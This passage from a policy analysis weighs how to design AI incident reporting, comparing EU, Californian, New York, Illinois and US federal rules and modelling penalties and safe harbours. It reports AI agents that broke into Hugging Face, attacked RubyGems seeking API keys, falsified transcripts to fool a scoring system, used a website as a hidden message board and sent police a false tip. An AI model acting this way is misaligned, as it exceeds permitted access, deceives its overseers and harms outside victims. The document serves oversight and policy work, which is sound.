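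The missing dates are a bigger problem. Gupta and colleagues begin with the fall in Japanese and American shares on 5 August 2024, which an International Monetary Fund official suggested AI-driven trading may have influenced. Their database would record that day as one event in Asia and another in the Americas. Nobody could tell from the records that the two events happened on the same day, or which came first. The proposed uses include early warnings and real-time risk dashboards, which both depend on knowing when events happened. Regulators could keep exact times for themselves and publish only the month or quarter, which would still hide most of the detail about a firm's strategy.

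Trading records also don't show why a system made a trade. Gupta and colleagues imagine an algorithm that trades on confidential information it found in a folder, and they expect the post-trade report to reveal that it used this information. The report would show the trade, but the evidence about the folder would be in the firm's own logs.

It would be more useful to build on records that firms already have to produce. EU trading rules require firms to identify the algorithms involved in their trades, so a regulator can trace a trade to an algorithm without waiting for the firm to report a problem. If agents had to identify themselves similarly when they made payments or uploaded software, RubyGems could have learned in May whose agents were attacking it.

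### What to copy and avoid for agents

Staged reports would work well for incidents involving AI agents. In the Medicare case, a deadline of 36 hours after OpenAI had documented the break-in would have required a first notice by 14 August, almost four weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

The duty on banks' service providers is also worth copying. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model could be required to warn the deployers whose agents use it, just as a payment processor must warn its banks. Developers and deployers could sensibly file jointly, as banks can, when each has part of the evidence. Immunity from lawsuits would help too, since a deployer may hesitate to report a fault in a supplier's model if the supplier could sue.

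Banking's secrecy rule is less suitable for AI incidents. A bank doesn't tell a customer that it has reported them because the customer is the suspect, but in most of the 2026 cases the outside party was the victim. Hugging Face, for example, needed to know whose agents had attacked it. A ban on warning the subject of a report makes sense only when a developer reports one of its own users for a suspected crime.

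DORA's criteria need some adjustment for agents. Many depend on the number of clients affected, the length of an outage or the cost, all of which could be low when an agent breaks into a single outside system. The intrusion criterion does not depend on these, but it requires malice, so an agent that breaks in to finish a harmless task may not meet it. An equivalent for agents should cover any unauthorised access. The SEC's test of importance to investors would miss many such cases. Merken and Scarcella point out that a US company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

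The greatest danger is combining a vague test for what must be reported with heavy fines for failing to report. Anthropic's search of its records in 2026 flagged 9.2 million transcripts for review. If the law required a report of anything that might suggest a loss of control, a cautious developer could have a model write up a large share of them at almost no cost, and the authority would have to find the few serious break-ins among them. A reporting fee might discourage this, but it would be odd to charge a small deployer that has just found a real problem. It would be simpler to set a narrow trigger and let one report cover every case caused by the same fault.

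An authority should also record from the start which reports it opens and what it does with them, because GAO found that this is hard to add later. It would also need to protect the reports, which could contain working methods for getting past a model's safeguards, some of which developers might not yet have blocked. *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (Treasury OIG, 2026) found that FinCEN, whose database holds people's financial details, had fallen short on several data protection requirements, according to FedScoop.

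## Deciding what to compel and how to protect those who report

A bank must report a suspicious customer. Most of the AI developers involved in the 2026 incidents had no such duty, or had one that officials thought did not apply. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold in the state's AI law, but that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Anyone designing a reporting regime has to decide which reports to compel and how to protect the companies and employees who make them.

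### The argument for compulsion

The argument rests on four claims:

- much of the harm from an incident falls on people outside the company;
- a company that reports bears the cost of its candour, while its rivals share the benefit;
- outsiders rarely discover an incident that a company keeps to itself;
- reports that people send in by choice cannot be compared or added up.

The 2026 cases support the claim about outsiders. RubyGems users risked having their API keys stolen, and the Philadelphia police received a false tip about a murder. A company has much less commercial reason to warn outsiders than to warn its own customers, who may leave if it doesn't.

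A developer that explains how its agents escaped from a test also helps its competitors, who can learn from the incident without getting the bad headlines. This deters a company less when others are reporting too, and one more admission probably did less harm to a developer's reputation once several had come forward in the summer of 2026. A mandate has a similar effect, because a company that reports alongside all its rivals does not stand out.

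The claim about discovery is harder to test, since nobody can count incidents that stay hidden. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies ideas from criminology to misbehaving agents, uses the term "dark figure" for offences missing from the official record. It cites a dataset from Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems. The dataset moved the date of the earliest known agent activity of this kind from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. Outsiders can evidently find some of what companies miss or don't disclose, but often only months later.

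Incident data have been hard to compare in both AI and medicine. The CSET paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) examined the two public databases that tried to record AI harms of every kind. AIAAIC had more than 1,100 incidents and controversies by July 2023, and the AI Incident Database had 547 incidents that September. The two classified harms differently, so neither total can be used to check the other. In healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Mandatory reports would be no easier to compare if every US state wrote its own definition, which is why Dixon and Frase want the federal government to set minimum requirements for everyone.

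Together, the four claims strongly support mandatory reporting of events that hurt or endanger outsiders who are unlikely to trace the cause. The case is weaker for faults that affect only a company's paying customers, because they will notice and complain.

### How a company decides whether to report

A simple model helps to show what a law can change. Suppose a company has found an incident that nobody else knows about, and considers only its own costs. It will report if

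C < p × L

where C is the cost of reporting, p is the chance that someone else will discover the incident if the company stays silent, and L is the cost to the company of being found out.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $2 million: $0.2 million to prepare the report, $1.3 million in fines and lawsuits that the report invites, and $0.5 million from bad publicity. If the company stayed silent and was found out, it would lose $10 million, because it would also have to explain its silence. If the chance of discovery is 10%, silence has an expected cost of $1 million, which is less than the cost of reporting, so the company stays silent. It would report only if the chance of discovery were above 20%.

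The formula does not include the harm to victims. The company would make the same choice whether the incident had cost other people $50,000 or $50 million, unless the greater harm also made discovery more likely or more expensive for the company.

A penalty F for failing to report raises the cost of being found out, so the company now reports if C < p × (L + F). With a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed $10 million. A safe harbour instead lowers C, the cost of reporting. If it removes the $1.3 million in fines and lawsuits, reporting costs only $0.7 million, and the company reports even without a penalty.

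| Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence, without a penalty | Penalty needed without a safe harbour | Penalty needed with a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 million | None | None |
| 10% | $1 million | Over $10 million | None |
| 1% | $0.1 million | Over $190 million | Over $60 million |

When discovery is very unlikely, a safe harbour is not enough by itself, because just preparing the report costs more than the expected cost of silence. A penalty works only if it is enormous, and penalties on that scale would encourage developers to report anything doubtful, as banks do. It would be better to make discovery more likely, since raising the chance from 1% to 10% cuts the necessary penalty from $190 million to $10 million. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer and rules on which data developers must keep, both of which would help. *AI Incident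 Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that governments support independent incident databases, which could be used to check what companies report.

The safe harbour must also leave companies that stay silent fully liable. If a law limited liability for everyone and cut the cost of being found out from $10 million to $5 million, the expected cost of silence at a 10% chance of discovery would fall to $0.5 million. The company would then keep quiet even though reporting had become cheaper.

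The model fits OpenAI's quick disclosure in the Hugging Face case and its slow disclosure in the Medicare case, where discovery seemed unlikely. But OpenAI eventually reported the Medicare breach, and the model doesn't account for a company that delays reporting to finish investigating.

A reporting mandate also assumes that the company knows about the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic did not detect the false murder tip until late September and told the police in early October. A penalty for late reporting would have brought that report forward by days at most. It might even discourage a company from searching its records, since the company would only have to report the incidents it found. A mandate therefore has to cover incidents the company should have known about, or require it to search for them.

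### Objections to compulsion

An authority may receive more reports than it can read, as banks' defensive filing shows. Limiting mandatory reports to a short list of serious events would reduce the number, but the authority would then hear less about near misses unless companies reported them voluntarily.

Early reports will also sometimes be wrong. Six weeks after the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR still disagreed about why they had done it. But the company could correct its first notice later, as staged reporting in finance allows. The risk of error is a stronger objection to public first notices, because a mistaken accusation is hard to take back. An authority could keep early notices confidential while still requiring the company to warn anyone affected.

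Security is a harder problem, because a useful report on an agent may describe an unfixed way around a model's safeguards or reveal how a developer trains its models. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes differential disclosure, in which different recipients get different information. For example, the authority might get the full account, other developers a description of the flaw and its fix, and the public a summary of what happened. This limits who sees each detail, but the authority's own files would still attract attackers. Officials might have to read the most dangerous details at the developer's offices and take no copy.

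Reports could also become evidence in court. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. This would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. One answer comes from US banking, where courts cannot obtain suspicious activity reports but the facts behind them are not secret. A similar rule for AI would let victims demand the agent's logs but not the company's analysis of them, so they would have to do more work to prove their case. The rule would also have to stop companies from recording inconvenient facts only in the report, which is another reason to specify which records they must preserve.

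The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less with one another if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. A law could address this by saying that a developer does not have to file a report just because a rival has told it about a threat, and that sharing a warning is not an admission of fault. It would be difficult to tell whether this worked. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Forum does not publish the number of exchanges under its members' agreement, which covers only national security and public safety risks.

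Small companies would find the same duties much harder to meet than OpenAI or Google would. A travel firm with ten employees can't keep a compliance team in case its booking agent causes an incident. It could use a short form, file jointly with the model's developer and report only the most serious incidents. Exempting small firms altogether would go too far, because their agents can break into other people's systems just as a large firm's can.

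Finally, a mandate may require very little. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, evaluators and companies, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. *Deviant Machines* concludes that nearly every incident it covers appears to fall outside California's definition, though it leaves individual cases to lawyers. A narrow mandate can even make it easier for a company to defend not reporting an incident, because the company can truthfully say the law did not require it.

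### Combining mandatory and voluntary reports

Dixon and Frase argue that a system with only one kind of reporting will miss too much, so they recommend a hybrid regime with three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, companies and individuals could volunteer others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. In the RubyGems case, a mandate could have required OpenAI to report the attempted theft of API keys once it learned of the attempt. An OpenAI engineer who saw an agent try something similar and fail could have used the voluntary channel, and the RubyGems maintainers could have used the public one.

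All the reports would go to a body independent of the companies. A central authority would set minimum requirements, and agencies could adapt these to their own sectors. A hospital regulator, for example, might ask for medical details that a banking regulator would not need. Dixon and Frase base this proposal on a comparison with healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. They note that the US government had begun to replace voluntary cybersecurity standards with mandates in selected areas. This is evidence of what governments have found necessary, but it doesn't show how well hybrid regimes work. Dixon and Frase also left perhaps the hardest part, choosing which incidents are reportable, to later research.

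The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the UK's technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents, and that existing regulators would probably miss new kinds of harm from the most advanced models. It wants the government to learn of such harms through established reporting processes instead of from the news. According to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*, the centre wants reports to help officials coordinate urgent responses, investigate root causes and spot early signs of larger harms. The first purpose in particular favours compulsion, because officials can't coordinate an urgent response to an incident they hear about months later. Spotting early signs depends more on collecting many small reports, which companies may give more freely if reporting is voluntary.

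The scope of the mandate is more disputed. The Frontier Model Forum wants narrow triggers, with voluntary reporting of near misses. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) favours a legal mandate on national security grounds and puts frontier AI development in the same category as civilian nuclear power and aviation. But its regime applies only after deployment, so it would have missed many of the 2026 incidents, which happened during training and testing. GovAI goes furthest and would extend mandates to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

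GovAI is clearly right about training and testing, because the victims of an intrusion suffer the same harm whether or not the agent's developer has released the model. Near misses are less straightforward. Outsiders almost never discover an agent's failed attempt, and discovery would do the company little harm, so even a large penalty for not reporting one might have no effect. A reward would probably work better. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests liability protection or "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses. For example, a regulator might reduce a later fine for a company with a good record of reporting them. It would make sense to compel reports of only the worst near misses, such as an agent that gains control of a system but is stopped before it does damage.

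### What a safe harbour should cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours as conditional. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, but some serious or bad-faith cases do not qualify. The waiver American pilots get for reporting to NASA has similar limits.

There are good arguments against safe harbours. If reporting is a duty, companies should not need a reward for it. Protection also makes incidents cheaper for the company, which may then spend less on preventing them. Immunity from private lawsuits would leave victims with losses they could otherwise have recovered from the company. And a company might stay silent for months, report only after hearing that a journalist is asking questions, and still qualify for protection.

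These objections tell against broad immunity more than against a narrow safe harbour, which might work as follows:

- a company qualifies only if it reports within the deadline and before it learns that someone else has found the incident;
- the authority waives or reduces its own fine for the fault that the company reported, and nobody can use the report itself as evidence against the company;
- the company must still fix the fault, warn those affected and compensate them where the law requires it;
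- a company loses protection if it lied, destroyed records, knowingly ran the risk or let the same fault recur.

Suppose a travel firm's booking agent buys 300 trips that customers never ordered. The firm discovers this on Monday and tells the customers and the authority on Wednesday. It would avoid a fine, but its customers could still demand their money back. If its staff had warned managers a month earlier and the managers had kept the agent running, the firm would get no protection.

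OpenAI would probably have failed this test in the Medicare case, because it waited 29 days after documenting the breach. The Hugging Face case is harder to judge. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI came forward, but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's staff had also let the test continue after an alarm on 27 June. Lawyers could dispute whether that amounts to knowingly running a risk, so a safe harbour would need to define its exclusions carefully.

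GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which is sensible because there is little evidence about how AI companies would respond to them. An authority could compare reports from before and during the pilot. It should look for incidents it would not otherwise have heard about, not just more reports, because a rise in trivial reports would also raise the total.

### Employees who report

A safe harbour protects the company, while whistleblower protection keeps employees from losing their jobs for speaking to an authority. In the model, protecting employees raises the chance that an incident is discovered. A manager who knows that any of twenty engineers could safely report an incident has less reason to expect it to stay secret.

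*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that such protection is common in rules for frontier AI, except in New York's RAISE Act and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary company pledges. Protection is particularly useful for agent incidents because staff may see a problem long before their managers consider it serious. OpenAI's staff noticed an agent breaking the rules in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

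Employees who report an incident should be protected whether or not it turns out to be legally reportable. Few engineers could apply California's definition correctly, and one who guessed wrong might lose their job. Protection should also cover contractors and outside evaluators, who often run the tests in which agents misbehave. A ban on retaliation matters more than a promise of anonymity, which is hard to keep in a small monitoring team.

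Employee reports could also make the company's safe harbour work better. If the company loses its protection once someone else reports the incident, it has a reason to report first. But managers might respond by telling fewer employees about incidents, which would make those incidents harder to investigate and fix.

### The White House's demand and its offer of protection

In the autumn of 2026, the US government tried both pressure and protection within about two months. On 29 September, the White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for cooperation over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

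The tone changed ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed visa applications on a State Department website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

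They did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary, described reporting as mandatory but noted that the penalties and enforcement process were unclear. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Stan. It put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system through which AI companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published the next day deals more narrowly with agents that escape their operators' control.

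At a task force meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The group also discussed how banks, energy firms and other critical infrastructure providers could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Reuters.

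Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's blog, said the task force had advised agencies to limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily reported critical incidents. This claim is doubtful because the post misdates the meeting, and the Reuters account that Constantin relays describes protection for infrastructure providers as an idea under discussion.

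On 7 December, the White House issued a memo telling agencies to "immediately review their existing policies" on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies are also to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Stan (2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report.

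Accounts differ on what the 12 months mean. Stan writes that agencies will spend them encouraging companies to share information, and The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) says the memo covers the next year. A Korean report, 정's *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (2026), treats the 12 months as the deadline for agencies to prepare their measures. A company deciding whether to report an incident would want to know whether protection starts now or might come a year later.

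A penalty for staying silent can work together with a safe harbour that makes reporting less risky. Neither is definite yet, since the October statement named no penalty and the December memo asks agencies to propose protections. A memo can change how federal agencies use their own powers, but it cannot stop a victim from suing or a state from enforcing its laws.

The memo also covers only incidents that companies have no legal obligation to disclose. If the October statement had created such an obligation, reports by AI developers would fall outside the memo. It probably did not, because no law or rule followed, which would leave developers free to stay silent. The memo's focus on cybersecurity leaves another gap. An agent's break-in at a government portal would presumably be covered, but the visa applications might not be, since the State Department said its systems were never compromised.

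A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would displace state rules on incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, warns that if a court struck down the bill's transparency duties, its ban on state rules could survive.

The memo is partly a stopgap for the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share data about cyber threats with the government or one another. The act also provides protection under antitrust law and shields defensive monitoring from wiretap rules. Congress wrote it with conventional attacks in mind, so it may protect a company that shares the traces an agent left in its network. It is much less clear that it would protect a developer that reports how its own training produced the agent's behaviour.

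The act has lapsed several times in two years and will expire again on 11 December unless Congress extends it. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). On 8 December, the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would briefly extend the act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending*). Constantin expects lawyers to gain a veto over what their companies share if the act lapses.

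## Deciding which events must be reported, and by whom

A trigger is the legal test for whether someone must report an event. A company needs to know whether an incident meets that test before it can weigh a penalty or a safe harbour. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have adopted triggers for the most capable AI models, and members of Congress have proposed others. Most of these triggers are based on deaths, injuries or disasters. The agents in the 2026 incidents broke into other people's systems but, as far as anyone knows, injured nobody, so their developers could often argue that they did not have to report the incidents.

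### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes one reporting duty on developers of powerful general-purpose models and another on suppliers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Both use the same definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes from Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
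- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition covers indirect harm, which suits agents because their mistakes often pass through other people and systems before anyone gets hurt. Other parts of the definition are harder to apply. DLA Piper reports broad criticism from industry that many of the terms are vague or undefined, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the question of how to judge seriousness uniformly. If an agent wipes a small firm's only customer list, two developers could reasonably disagree about whether the incident must be reported, because that depends on whether data count as property and whether a loss that ruins one small firm is "serious".

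Article 55 sets the reporting duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must report "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

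Exact deadlines come from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. The time for a first report runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
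- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The five-day category describes the attack on Hugging Face much better than the Act's own definition, which does not mention break-ins. But a voluntary code cannot widen that definition, so a developer could still argue that a break-in was not a serious incident if it did no serious harm. The Commission has at least tried to make reporting less daunting by publishing a template and making clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes.

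Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to tell the authority in the country where an incident occurred as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. The guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* gives a maximum of 15 days after the supplier becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for the most severe or widespread cases. The supplier may submit an incomplete first report.

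A 2026 amendment gave companies more time to prepare by postponing the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the reporting duty two purposes, early warning and accountability. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both. Comments on the draft closed on 7 November 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), but no final version seems to have followed. Even after 2027, Article 73 will leave out many agents, because a general coding or research agent is a high-risk system only if someone uses it for one of the purposes on the Act's list.

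### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
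- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Deception by a model is therefore the only event that can be reportable without hurting anyone, and the developer must still see a link to a possible catastrophe.

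Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the duty to report applies to any developer that has trained a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But the penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers face no fine under this law if they fail to report.

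SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the companies that do face it. In the earlier example, a company with a 10% chance of discovery would benefit from reporting only if the penalty exceeded $10 million. In the EU, a company with annual sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. Discovery is also uncertain. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

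New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect in 2027. Legislators in both states based their laws on SB 53 but shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists incident categories that closely match California's, including the requirement that a loss of control cause death or bodily injury. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a more important difference, which is that the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A developer therefore can't delay a report by continuing to investigate, as OpenAI did after it had documented the Medicare breach.

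| Law | Trigger | Reporting clock | Recipient | Enforcement | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
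| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The same | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most severe cases | Authority in the country where the incident occurred | Penalties that member states set | Suppliers of high-risk systems |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from access to weights; deception that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
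| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incidents, modelled on California's | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Frontier developers |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Critical safety incidents, modelled on California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | The agency and the attorney general | Frontier developers |

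A developer cannot easily avoid these laws by moving. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in California, New York or Illinois, which effectively means every major developer in the world.

### Bills in Congress

No federal statute requires AI developers to report incidents of this kind. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovery, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders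 and committee chairs of the most serious ones.

This list is wider than California's because it includes security breaches and does not seem to require an injury. But Commerce would decide which models the law covers. It would also decide which events are serious enough to report, after consulting developers and other experts. The bill could therefore produce a broad regime or a very narrow one. For example, an agent's failed attempt to evade its operator's control might count as a dangerous capability, or might fall below Commerce's threshold.

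The FRONTIER Act would displace the state rules on incident reporting. With one national rule, developers would not have to report the same incident to California, New York and Illinois in different forms. California's SB 53 already offers a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the state's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, so a developer that complies with the federal standard need not report twice. This keeps the state rule in force until officials are satisfied with the federal one, whereas the FRONTIER Act would remove the state rule at once, even if the federal rule turned out to cover fewer incidents.

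### California's threshold and the Hugging Face attack

California said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). But the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost.

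The state's view is easy to follow because nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and nobody has suggested damage anywhere near $1 billion. The best argument against it relies on the deception category. METR found that the agents had falsified some transcripts and were trying to fool OpenAI's scoring system. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. Even so, a report would be due only if the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it did, and the developer makes the first judgement.

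SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered more. It would have made a model's autonomous behaviour reportable if nobody had requested it and it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to strengthen the law after the attack. A stricter law might burden OpenAI less now that it has disclosed so much, but its request weakens the claim that developers could not tolerate a wider trigger. California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), so the state can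 demand information even if no report was due.

In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change would not have made a clear difference to any of the 2026 incidents, since none caused deaths or serious injuries. It might strengthen the argument about deception, because an increased risk of one death is easier to show than an increased risk of 50. The more useful part of the bill would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. The legislature can take up the bill in January.

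*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law as a way of producing evidence. In the report's view, the law relies on developers to manage risks and disclose what they find, while giving government the means to check. Incident reports matter a great deal to that approach because a developer's published safety framework describes only what the developer intends to do. The report concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state has so far had very little to check, because none of the year's best-known incidents clearly met the law's trigger for reporting.

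### The dispute over reporting to the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but might not require one for future incidents. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a consultancy's blog post, Hennis (2026) doubts that even this report was compulsory.

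The definition supports arguments both for and against reporting the attack. The attack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, but the agents used other people's login credentials, which could breach data protection law, and downloaded private code, which might count as serious harm to property. The Code of Practice strengthens the argument for reporting because it lists cyberattacks.

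The RubyGems case was less clear, and OpenAI did not report it. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the duty fairly narrowly. OpenAI said that the RubyGems tasks were harmless and that it could not confirm the claims that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If a developer has to report only what it can confirm, poor records could excuse it from reporting. Illinois' reasonable-belief test handles this better, because the outside researchers' evidence might have been enough to start the reporting period.

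The incidents have also led the Commission to examine how OpenAI and Anthropic control their models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests dealt with security, external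 evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. Bloomberg reported that it was preparing proceedings against both companies and might open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson, however, said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU, which suggests that where the harm occurs may matter.

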